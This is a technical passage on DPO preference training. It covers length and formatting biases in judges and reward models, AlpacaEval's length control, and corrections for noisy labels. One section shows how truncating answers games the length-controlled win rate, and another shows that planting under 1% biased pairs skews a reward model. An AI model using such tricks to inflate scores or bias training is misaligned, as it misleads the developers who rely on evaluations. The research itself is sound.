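*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that the responses users chose on Chatbot Arena averaged 192 words, while the ones they rejected averaged 160. When GPT-4 compared answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, the averages were 325 and 239. The longer answers may also have been better, so these differences don't prove that the labels are biased.

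Some labellers favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on solutions to GSM8K problems. One Llama-based model preferred the correct solution to a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but 56% when it was verbose. An older DeBERTa model showed the opposite pattern, preferring the correct solution 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was verbose.

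DPO can make responses shorter or longer, depending on which the preference data favors. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes training a model to write more conversationally. The judge chose the shorter response in 68% of the pairs it labelled consistently, and after DPO on 240 pairs, the median answer was 75 characters long.

The loss can also add a length effect. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in both responses. With β at 0.1, a response of 300 tokens gains an implicit reward of 0.6 and one of 100 tokens gains 0.2. If the longer response is the chosen one, the implicit margin grows by 0.4, even though every token's log-probability rose equally. A general rise in token probabilities therefore lowers the loss on pairs with a longer chosen response, and a general fall lowers it on pairs with a shorter one. *Length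 Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO training is sensitive to length for similar reasons, and reports that a modified loss cut output length by 10–40% while improving performance.

Adding up the tokens is not in itself a mistake, because in DPO's ideal solution a response's implicit reward equals its true reward plus a constant, whatever its length. The average change per token is therefore smaller in a long response. But real training stops well short of this solution and may instead change all tokens together, which is easier.

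*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows the effect of length on scores. A reward model scored the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT and after six kinds of preference training. The scores rose almost exactly in order of average length, from 4.9 at 310 tokens to 6.7 at 383 tokens. We can't tell from such a reward model's scores whether the extra tokens made the answers better.

### How AlpacaEval controls for length

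Dubois and colleagues correct for length with a logistic regression. For each model, they predict the probability that its answer beats the baseline's as

σ(a + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ × γ).

Here a is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, which affects some models more than others. Because tanh levels off, making a long answer even longer changes the prediction little. Setting ΔL to zero and averaging the predictions over the 805 instructions gives an estimate of the result at equal length.

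For example, suppose a model is as strong as the baseline, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, which gives the model a predicted 65% chance of winning. If the two answers were the same length, the predicted chance would be 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the evidence for that improvement was borderline (p = 0.07).

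The regression corrects only for the features it includes, so any bias towards lists or the judge's own writing remains unless someone adds those features. It also can't separate length from useful content, so if a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, the regression attributes some of that advantage to length and removes it. If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the estimate at equal length is an extrapolation.

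Models can also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to the short length of the cut answers, so the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, compared with an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. Limiting the size of φ, as the published version does, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

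### How much of the gain survives

DPO made answers much longer in early experiments. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH and TL;DR. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens versus 76 in Anthropic-HH and 38 versus 35 in TL;DR. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long as the responses in the data.

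Park and colleagues attribute this to how the implicit reward behaves on unfamiliar text. Length was only weakly related to the implicit reward of responses in the dataset, but it explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward of the trained model's own answers. Part of that relationship would appear even if the model had no preference for long answers. On average, a model gives the tokens it samples a higher probability than the reference model does, so the implicit rewards of its own answers tend to grow with length.

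Ferrara and colleagues more recently measured a smaller but still substantial increase in length using MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared responses. DPO lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and from 310 to 378 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Findings for KTO range from almost no change in length (Ethayarajh and colleagues) to a doubling (Guo and colleagues, 2025).

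However, longer answers don't account for most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained four models with DPO and, separately, with KTO. The table shows how many points each method added to the SFT model's win rate, with and without length control.

| Starting model | DPO, ordinary | DPO, length-controlled | KTO, ordinary | KTO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
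| Mistral-7B, base | 6.3 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 10.2 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 10.9 | 12.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 12.6 | 14.3 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Length control reduced the gain only for the Mistral instruct model, by at most 1.5 points. DPO made the Llama instruct model's answers slightly shorter, from 1,899 characters to 1,837, while adding 14.3 points. Length therefore can't explain that improvement, though a preference for some other feature of style could.

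Length matters more when we compare one preference-trained model with another. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, length control lowered one KTO model's win rate from 33.2% to 29.7%, and lowered the win rate of a DPO model that picked the best of 16 samples from 34.9% to 30.0%. Both models wrote answers about a quarter longer than the baseline's. Geng and colleagues found that training on GPT-4o's labels gave answers about 200 characters longer than training on the size rule's labels, and think this explains the lower length-controlled score from GPT-4o's labels. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares DPO with a variant that balances the pushes on the two responses. The variant had the higher ordinary win rate in only nine of 16 combinations of settings, which gives little reason to prefer it, but it had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13.

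### Adding a length term to the margin

Park and colleagues' remedy starts from the RLHF objective. They subtract a penalty of α for each token, so that the model maximises r(y) − α|y| while staying close to the reference model, where |y| is the number of tokens. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, except that the reward becomes

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z + α|y|,

and the loss becomes

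loss = −log σ(m + α(|chosen| − |rejected|)).

With the added term, length accounts for part of the label. In the pencil example, the chosen response is 180 tokens longer. At α = 0.01, the term is 1.8 and the pair's starting weight drops from 0.5 to 0.14, so the model learns less from it. If the shorter response had been chosen, the weight would have risen to 0.86.

With this loss, Park and colleagues could lower β to 0.05 and still get answers as short as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5. At matched length, win rates judged by GPT-4 were up to 15–20% higher. Much of that gain may come from the lower β, which lets the model change more in ways other than length. At the same β, the length term shortened the answers without significantly changing the win rate, which is still a good result because the judge tends to favour longer answers.

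Later tests of the length term found modest gains. Meng and colleagues found that it changed the length-controlled win rate by between −0.6 and +2.3 points compared with plain DPO. Ferrara and colleagues found that an α of 0.005 removed 77% of the length DPO had added in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. An α of 0.02 shortened the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens, but 70% of them used Markdown formatting (such as headings, bold text and lists), compared with 62% under DPO. Training seems to have pushed the model towards more formatting instead of longer answers.

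BA-DPO instead learns the size of the correction, θ, along with the model. It counts a response as long if it is at least 1.5 times the length of the other response in the pair. It adds θ to the margin when the chosen response is long and subtracts θ when the rejected one is. This removed about half of the added length. But Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels can't determine how much of the preference for length is bias, because raising θ and lowering the reward for long responses by the same amount leaves every predicted label unchanged. The split between bias and real preference therefore depends on where training starts, and judging whether it is right requires knowing what the developer wants.

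### Averaging over tokens

Another remedy divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

implicit reward = (β / |y|) × log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

In the example with a rise of 0.02 per token, both responses now get the same implicit reward, so the margin is zero. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses this version with β = 5, as do Geng and colleagues. A theoretical drawback is that the loss no longer follows from the RLHF objective that DPO solves.

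SimPO goes further and drops the reference model:

loss = −log σ[(β / |chosen|) log π(chosen) − (β / |rejected|) log π(rejected) − γ].

If every token has a probability of 0.8, a response's average log-probability is −0.22 whether it has 120 tokens or 300. SimPO scores responses by this average, so neither length has an advantage. The γ term sets how far the chosen response's score must exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

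On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's. Without length control, its lead was larger in three of the four settings, and some of that lead came from longer answers, which were up to 26% longer than DPO's. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, but for the Mistral instruct model the length-controlled rate was 32.1% and the raw rate was 34.8%.

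Without the division by length, SimPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for the base Mistral model, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. DPO also adds up log-probabilities over tokens, but its comparison with the reference model cancels much of the effect. Meng and colleagues found that the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability per token was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with it.

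Ferrara and colleagues' results also suggest that the sum over tokens isn't the main cause of longer answers. They tested SamPO, a DPO variant that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. If summing over unequal numbers of tokens had caused most of the lengthening, SamPO's answers should have been shorter than DPO's, but they were longer by 36 tokens for the smaller model and 5 for the larger.

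SimPO has drawbacks besides length. It adds a setting to tune, γ, and its loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. However, training without a reference model takes about 20% less time and 10% less memory. SimPO lowered all four models' accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 18 points. DPO lowered their scores too, by clearly less than SimPO for two models and slightly more for the other two.

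### Matching lengths in the data

Developers can also change the data instead of the loss. Balancing the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses isn't enough. If the chosen response is 20 characters shorter in nine pairs and 180 characters longer in a tenth, the averages are equal, but the shorter response is still the chosen one in nine of the ten pairs. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* reports that balancing lengths across the dataset did not stop the answers from shrinking.

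Its developers then kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 30 characters, which left 90 pairs. The answers were still too short, probably because the conversational style they wanted tends to be brief, so the model could learn brevity from the style itself. Adding an SFT loss to DPO raised the median length to 173 characters, but the model lost the style. With so few pairs, these results only suggest that matching lengths doesn't guarantee a neutral effect on length.

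*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) keeps the ordinary DPO loss but makes the preference signal less dependent on length. It reports higher length-controlled win rates than ordinary DPO or Park and colleagues' version of it.

### Lists, bold text, emojis and tone

Zhang and colleagues measured preferences for formatting with 200 pairs of responses per feature. The responses in each pair were identical except that one had the feature removed. An unbiased judge would choose the version with the feature half the time.

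| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic, a judge model | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 85.0 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr-β, using DPO's implicit reward | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 21.0 |

The biases are strong but differ between judges, so changing the judge can change which habits a model learns. People also favoured bold text, lists and an affirmative tone, though less than GPT-4 did, and showed no preference for emojis. In the Chatbot Arena data, 7.3% of chosen responses and 6.5% of rejected ones had an affirmative tone. Zephyr-β was trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, truthfulness and other qualities separately. Zhang and colleagues found less formatting bias in that dataset than in others.

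A small number of pairs can bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added pairs in which only the chosen response had that formatting. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each mixture and repeated the test with matched responses.

| Share of planted pairs | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
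| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The unfiltered dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. This small number can matter because the two responses in each pair differ only in the feature, the preference is always in the same direction, and the rest of the data gives the reward model almost no evidence about the feature.

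Zhang and colleagues next had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, ranked them with four of the reward models, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Bold text and lists became more common with every reward model, including the one with no planted pairs, so removing formatted responses from the reward model's training data didn't prevent the increase. We can't infer from this experiment how DPO would respond to the same small share of planted pairs in its own data, because they used the planted pairs to train the reward model, which then labelled all of DPO's pairs.

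Ferrara and colleagues planted a sizable bias directly in the DPO labels. They ended each response with a name and simulated annotators who, on average, chose a woman's name over a man's in about 73% of otherwise equal pairs. The reference model signed with women's and men's names equally often. After DPO, the smaller model gave women's names a probability of 96%. DPO's ideal solution amplifies a bias in this way whenever β is below 1.

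Real formatting labels had a much weaker effect. The annotators in MultiPref favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured longer answers, but DPO raised the smaller model's use of Markdown only from 58% to 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ferrara and colleagues adjusted this figure for length, so it excludes any formatting that came with the longer answers. Even so, the strength of a preference in the labels doesn't reliably predict how much the model's behaviour will change.

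### Telling useful detail from padding

Some answers need to be long, so removing every effect of length would be a mistake. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method for teaching a model facts from articles. Before answering, the trained model recalls the article and states its grounds, in about 200 words at the best setting. On 443 questions that only this model answered correctly, the recalled grounds typically contained the answer.

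With too much training, the same model began to pad its responses. In the responses that reached the length limit, the final answer typically appeared after only 6% of the text, and the rest repeated an explanation. One response contained the same sentence 23 times.

Text after the final answer can't have helped the model reach it, so evaluators can cut that text and check whether readers lose anything they need. Text before the answer may have helped, but deleting it afterwards wouldn't show whether it did. To test that, evaluators can set a lower word limit before the model starts and see whether accuracy falls.

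Researchers can test whether a judge favors length by rewriting a response to be two or three times as long without changing the answer, as *One Bias After Another* does with GSM8K solutions. A judge that consistently prefers the longer versions may be rewarding length, although some of the added explanation could help a beginner. A factorial experiment, which varies length and quality separately, gives stronger evidence.

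Tests with checkable answers are another safeguard. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, DPO raised a Llama instruct model's score on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 by 14.3 points but lowered its score on the GSM8K math test from 68.7 to 49.8.

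## What do wrong labels do to training, and can they be corrected?

Random mistakes in the labels weaken a preference, but consistent ones, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer, can reverse it.

### Errors and disagreements

Random flips are independent of the prompt and the responses, so every label has the same chance of being wrong. Other errors are more common when the two responses are close in quality and the annotator is partly guessing. Systematic bias depends on a feature such as length. Real disagreement isn't an error, because two people with different preferences can each label the pair correctly by their own standards.

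You can't tell from a single label which of these happened, but repeated labels help. If people change their own labels within days, a difference in taste is an unlikely explanation. If two people consistently give opposite labels, their tastes probably differ. High agreement doesn't rule out a bias that everyone shares.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. If a pair's two labels are each wrong with probability ε, independently, the expected agreement is 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), which equals 68% when ε is 0.2, or one wrong label in five. Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46 pairs) where people had first called a response "much" better and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly" better. More frequent errors on close pairs would produce this gap, but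 so could chance, since the samples are small.

Different people disagree more. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different verdicts half the time, a figure that seems to include cases where only one of them saw a tie. In 2,885 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. The groups disagreed about as often when the models that produced the responses were far apart in quality as when they were close. This doesn't rule out errors on close pairs, because models of very different quality can still produce similar responses.

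*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports disagreement in 24% of the examples in HelpSteer2, after excluding those where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference.

Judge models are no more consistent. When Jha swapped the order of the two responses in MultiPref comparisons, three judge models reversed their verdicts 24–45% of the time. When a judge's verdict stayed the same, it matched the expert majority 43–47% of the time and the crowd majority 47–54%. Developers can turn a preference for the first response into random noise by shuffling the order, but this doesn't work for a preference for longer responses, because a response is the same length in either position.

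*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects error rates from earlier work, measured against more trusted labels such as those of experts. The rates ranged from 19% to 37% for people, 15% to 41% for judge models and 21% to 37% for reward models. They include real disagreement as well as errors.

### Random flips shrink the margin

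Let η be the probability that an annotator who makes no mistakes prefers response A to response B, and ε the probability of a flip. A label favours A if a preference for A survives, which has probability (1 − ε)η, or if a preference for B flips, which has probability ε(1 − η). Adding these gives the observed preference,

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)η.

DPO's ideal implicit margin is log [q / (1 − q)]. If η is 0.9, it shrinks as follows:

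| Flip rate ε | Observed preference q | Ideal implicit margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The margin keeps its sign as long as ε is below 0.5. Margins for clear preferences shrink the most, because at ε = 0.2 no ideal margin can exceed log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.

The ideal model can still change a great deal, because its log-odds shift by the margin divided by β. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.05 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 35,000. Wrong labels have a larger effect on how much data training needs. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) finds that when a fraction ε of labels is randomly flipped, a loss corrected for the flips needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips, 25 times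 at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

All this assumes that the model learns from many similar pairs, so that right and wrong labels can offset one another. With only one label per pair, a large model that trains for long enough can fit the wrong labels individually.

Errors on close pairs can be less harmful. Gao, Alon and Metzler simulated them by letting A win with probability σ(difference in score / γ), where a larger γ means more errors. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with every score divided by γ, so the ideal margins are also divided by γ and keep their signs. Dividing β by γ as well gives the same ideal model as before.

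### Consistent errors can reverse it

Systematic bias needs two flip rates. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, use the general formula

q = (1 − ε_A)η + ε_B(1 − η),

where ε_A is the chance that a preference for A becomes a label for B, and ε_B the chance of the opposite error.

Suppose annotators like short answers. They mislabel 60% of the pairs in which the longer response is better, but only 5% of those in which the shorter one is. If A is the longer response and η is 0.9, then q = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.365. The ideal margin is −0.55, so DPO learns to prefer the worse response. With 100 labels, the estimate of q has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 10,000, the standard error is about half a point, so the estimate is even more likely to fall below 0.5 and give the wrong preference.

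The average error rate can hide this. If the longer response is better in only a fifth of pairs, these annotators get 16% of all labels wrong, and random flips at that rate wouldn't reverse any preference. Weak preferences reverse most easily. With η at 0.6 and ε_B still at 5%, any ε_A above 20% reverses the preference.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how much wrong labels harm DPO by training T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, on preference data with added errors at rates from 5% to 50%. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering requests for help. The model wrote both responses in each pair, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels, some of which the researchers then corrupted. After DPO, they used the same reward model to compare the trained model's responses with the SFT model's.

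Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but the gain disappeared by 50%. The formula helps explain the steep fall. Going from no noise to 10% removes a fifth of the labels' average pull in the right direction, but going from 40% to 50% removes all that is left.

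With completely random labels, the win rate fell below 50%, so DPO had no benefit here that was independent of the labels. Such a benefit might still explain Lee and colleagues' gains from preferring wrong answers, since they used a much stronger model and a different task.

Gao, Alon and Metzler found that random flips, errors on close pairs and simulated reward-model errors did similar harm when the error rate was the same. They conclude that the rate of errors matters more than the type. However, their experiment doesn't test systematic bias, because none of these error types favours a feature such as length.

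They also tried to limit the damage by changing the training settings. Raising β did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate, and increasing dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) lowered it significantly.

### Corrections that assume a flip rate

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the loss for the observed label with the loss for the opposite label:

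loss = (1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) + ε L(rejected, chosen),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. At ε = 0.2 the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. This keeps the model from becoming too sure of any one label, but it doesn't undo the flips. In the running example, the mixture acts like labels that favour A with probability 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. The ideal margin falls to 0.59, further from the clean value of 2.20 than ordinary DPO's 1.05.

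Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO subtracts the opposite loss instead:

loss = [(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2 the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Labels favour A with probability 0.74, so the total weight on A is 1.33 × 0.74 − 0.33 × 0.26 = 0.9, the true preference. The average loss therefore equals the loss on clean labels, and the ideal margin returns to 2.20.

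The three losses also push a pair with different strength. At ε = 0.2, the weights on the gradient are:

| Implicit margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

Conservative DPO subtracts ε from DPO's weight on each pair. With ε = 0.2, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 1.39, and training pulls larger margins back toward that value. Robust DPO instead adds ε/(1 − 2ε), so training always favors a larger margin, even on a pair whose label is flipped. It relies on similar pairs with correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones. Under all three losses, a pair has more influence when the model's ranking strongly contradicts the label than when it matches the label, whereas KTO gives little weight to examples with such a strong contradiction.

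Both corrections need a value for ε. The next table gives their ideal margins in the running example when the true rate is 0.2 but the developer assumes another:

| Assumed rate | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | No limit |

As the assumed rate of wrong labels rises, conservative DPO learns smaller margins and robust DPO becomes overconfident. Above a rate of 0.26, robust DPO's margin grows without limit. Neither method can repair a systematic reversal. For the annotators who like short answers, robust DPO at ε = 0.2 moves the ideal margin from −0.55 to −0.97, which is worse than no correction. Robust DPO also treats some real minority preferences as errors. At the same ε, if people truly split 74 to 26, it trains the model as if they split 90 to 10.

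A single flip rate for the whole dataset is also unrealistic when some pairs are harder to judge than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss whose flip probability varies by pair, but the developer then has to estimate many rates instead of one.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs. A sentiment classifier supplied the clean labels and scored the results. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.88, while conservative DPO scored 0.83 and robust DPO scored 0.99. This was an easy case for the theory, because the flips were random, the researchers knew the rate, and they kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment.

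On Anthropic-HH, where the rate is unknown, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 because it best predicted held-out labels. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. However, accuracy on held-out labels is an imperfect guide. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found that a model can predict more labels correctly by getting weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones, and that this can make the responses it generates worse.

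### Corrections that discount suspicious pairs

Other methods don't assume a flip rate and instead reduce the influence of pairs whose labels look wrong to the model. Dr.DPO, by Wu and colleagues, draws on distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for data that differ somewhat from the sample. It replaces the average loss in a batch with

−β′ log [average of exp(−loss / β′)],

which gives each pair a weight in proportion to exp(−loss / β′). With β′ at 1, this is σ(m). Multiplied by DPO's own weight, it becomes σ(m) × σ(−m), the same shape as KTO's weight. The developer must choose β′, which sets how strongly to discount pairs with a high loss.

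Qu and colleagues' method, PACMR-DPO, learns the weights during training. In the running example, giving labels for A 3.2 times the weight of labels for B would restore the margin from 1.05 to 2.20. Nobody knows the right ratio for a real pair, so a small network sets the weight from the sum and the difference of the pair's two implicit rewards. Each training step has three parts:

1. The language model takes a trial step with the current weights.
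2. It compares pairs of responses under their original prompts and under versions translated into Chinese and back. A second loss measures how far its confident preferences change with the rewording.
3. The small network adjusts the weights to lower that second loss, and the language model takes its real step.

PACMR-DPO needs neither a flip rate nor any clean labels. However, Qu and colleagues' proof assumes clean preferences for the second loss, and the practical method uses consistency across rewordings of the prompt as a substitute. A model that has learned to prefer long answers will probably still prefer them after the prompt is reworded, so this check can't expose a systematic bias.

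To compare the corrections, Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on summaries (TL;DR) and dialogue (Anthropic-HH) with randomly flipped preference labels. GPT-5.1 compared each model's responses to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO at the same flip rate. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Method | TL;DR, 20% flips | 30% | 40% | HH, 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
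|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | −21.9 | −24.4 | −14.8 | −20.8 | −20.9 | −9.3 |
| IPO | −41.5 | −28.5 | −13.1 | −33.6 | −23.3 | −11.4 |
| Robust DPO | 32.9 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 22.1 |
| Dr.DPO | 44.4 | 51.8 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 44.0 | 23.6 |
| PACMR-DPO | 47.6 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 44.9 | 60.8 | 24.0 |

Conservative DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO in every comparison, as expected from its smaller ideal margin. PACMR-DPO had the highest score in all six columns, but it led Dr.DPO by more than 5 points in only two of them, and with 800 prompts the smaller leads could be due to chance. A much simpler rule, weighting each pair by σ(m), came within about 1 point of Dr.DPO on summaries and within 6 points on dialogue. This rule is nearly the same as Dr.DPO's when β′ is 1.

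On summaries with 20% of the labels flipped, the learned weights averaged 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.52 and 0.50. PACMR-DPO still beat DPO by 24 points on that dialogue data, so recognising flipped labels probably wasn't the main reason for the gain.

*CompassDPO* (2026) reports a similar comparison on safety data with up to 30% of the labels flipped. Every method got worse as noise increased. Dr.DPO performed best among the existing methods, as it did in five of Qu and colleagues' six tests. Conservative DPO slowed the decline in this experiment, so whether it does worse than ordinary DPO may depend on the task or the settings.

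### Remove, relabel or correct the loss?

Developers can also look for wrong labels before training, then remove those pairs or reverse their labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods by training Llama-3-8B with DPO on four datasets. It tested five ways of detecting bad pairs with both removal and reversal. Removal gave a higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

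The best detector was a majority vote among six reward models. Removing the pairs it flagged was the only method that achieved a higher average reward than training on the original data for all four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety judgements, removing these pairs raised the average from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing their labels lowered it to 3.2. Because a reward model also scored the results, average reward may favour cleaning by reward models.

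Better labels may not explain all the gains. Two of the 13 methods ignore the labels and select 6,000 prompts by complexity or variety, and they did well on several datasets. None of the methods removes pairs at random, so some of the improvement could come from training on less data.

Chowdhury and colleagues' rule allows a rough comparison with loss correction, because it makes n pairs with random flips worth about n(1 − 2ε)² clean pairs. Take 1,000 pairs with 200 wrong labels and a detector that flags 200 pairs:

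| Treatment | Clean pairs equivalent, if 60% of flags are right | If 90% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the loss, without a detector | 360 | 360 |
| Remove the flagged pairs | 512 | 722 |
| Reverse the flagged labels | 462 | 846 |

Reversing flagged labels is the better choice when more than about 70% of the flags are right. Below that, it creates too many new errors. Correcting the loss requires no extra labelling, but it only removes the bias from noisy labels and can't recover the information they lack. Developers who clean the data and then use robust DPO should also lower the assumed flip rate, since overestimating it is more dangerous than underestimating it.

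Another option is to buy more labels. If 20% of labels are flipped, labelling 3,000 different pairs once is worth about 1,080 clean pairs. Using the same number of labels to label 1,000 pairs three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate to 10.4%, but is worth only about 630 clean pairs. If responses are cheap, it is therefore better to buy new pairs for training, while repeated labels on a small sample are useful for measuring disagreement.

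Filtering helps only if the filter can find the wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept the pairs for which their reward model was most confident. This improved results when wrong labels were concentrated on closely matched pairs or came from a noisy reward model, even though a typical cutoff discarded more than half the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random. The filter seems to have used only the size of the score margin, without checking whether the label agreed with the scores. The same reward model had supplied the correct labels, so that check could have found every flip.

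### Preferences that no single score fits

Even carefully labeled data can contain preferences that a model with one score per response cannot represent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by about 17 percentage points, however many labels we collect.

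*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, ICML 2026) proves the general result that when a single score can't represent the preferences, training finds the closest preferences that a single score can represent. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, averaged over the comparisons in the data. DPO minimises the same loss, with implicit rewards as the scores.

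They demonstrated this with two simulated sets of preferences among 16 items. One score per item could fit the first set but not the second, though the best-fitting scores were the same for both. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came about equally close to the best-fitting scores in both cases, but the average error in the predicted preferences was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second.

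Random flips can also cause a poor fit, so a poor fit doesn't prove that people disagree. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 4, 2 and 0. With 20% of labels flipped, the ideal margin is 0.99 for both A over B and B over C. For a single score to fit, the margin for A over C would have to be 1.97, but the ideal margin is only 1.32.

However, random flips below 50% don't change which response wins a pair on average, so they can't turn a consistent ranking into a circle. A circle that persists over many repeated labels needs another explanation, such as systematic bias or groups with different tastes. Keeping each annotator's labels separate can help distinguish these causes. In the example, each group has a consistent ranking, and the circle appears only when we combine them.

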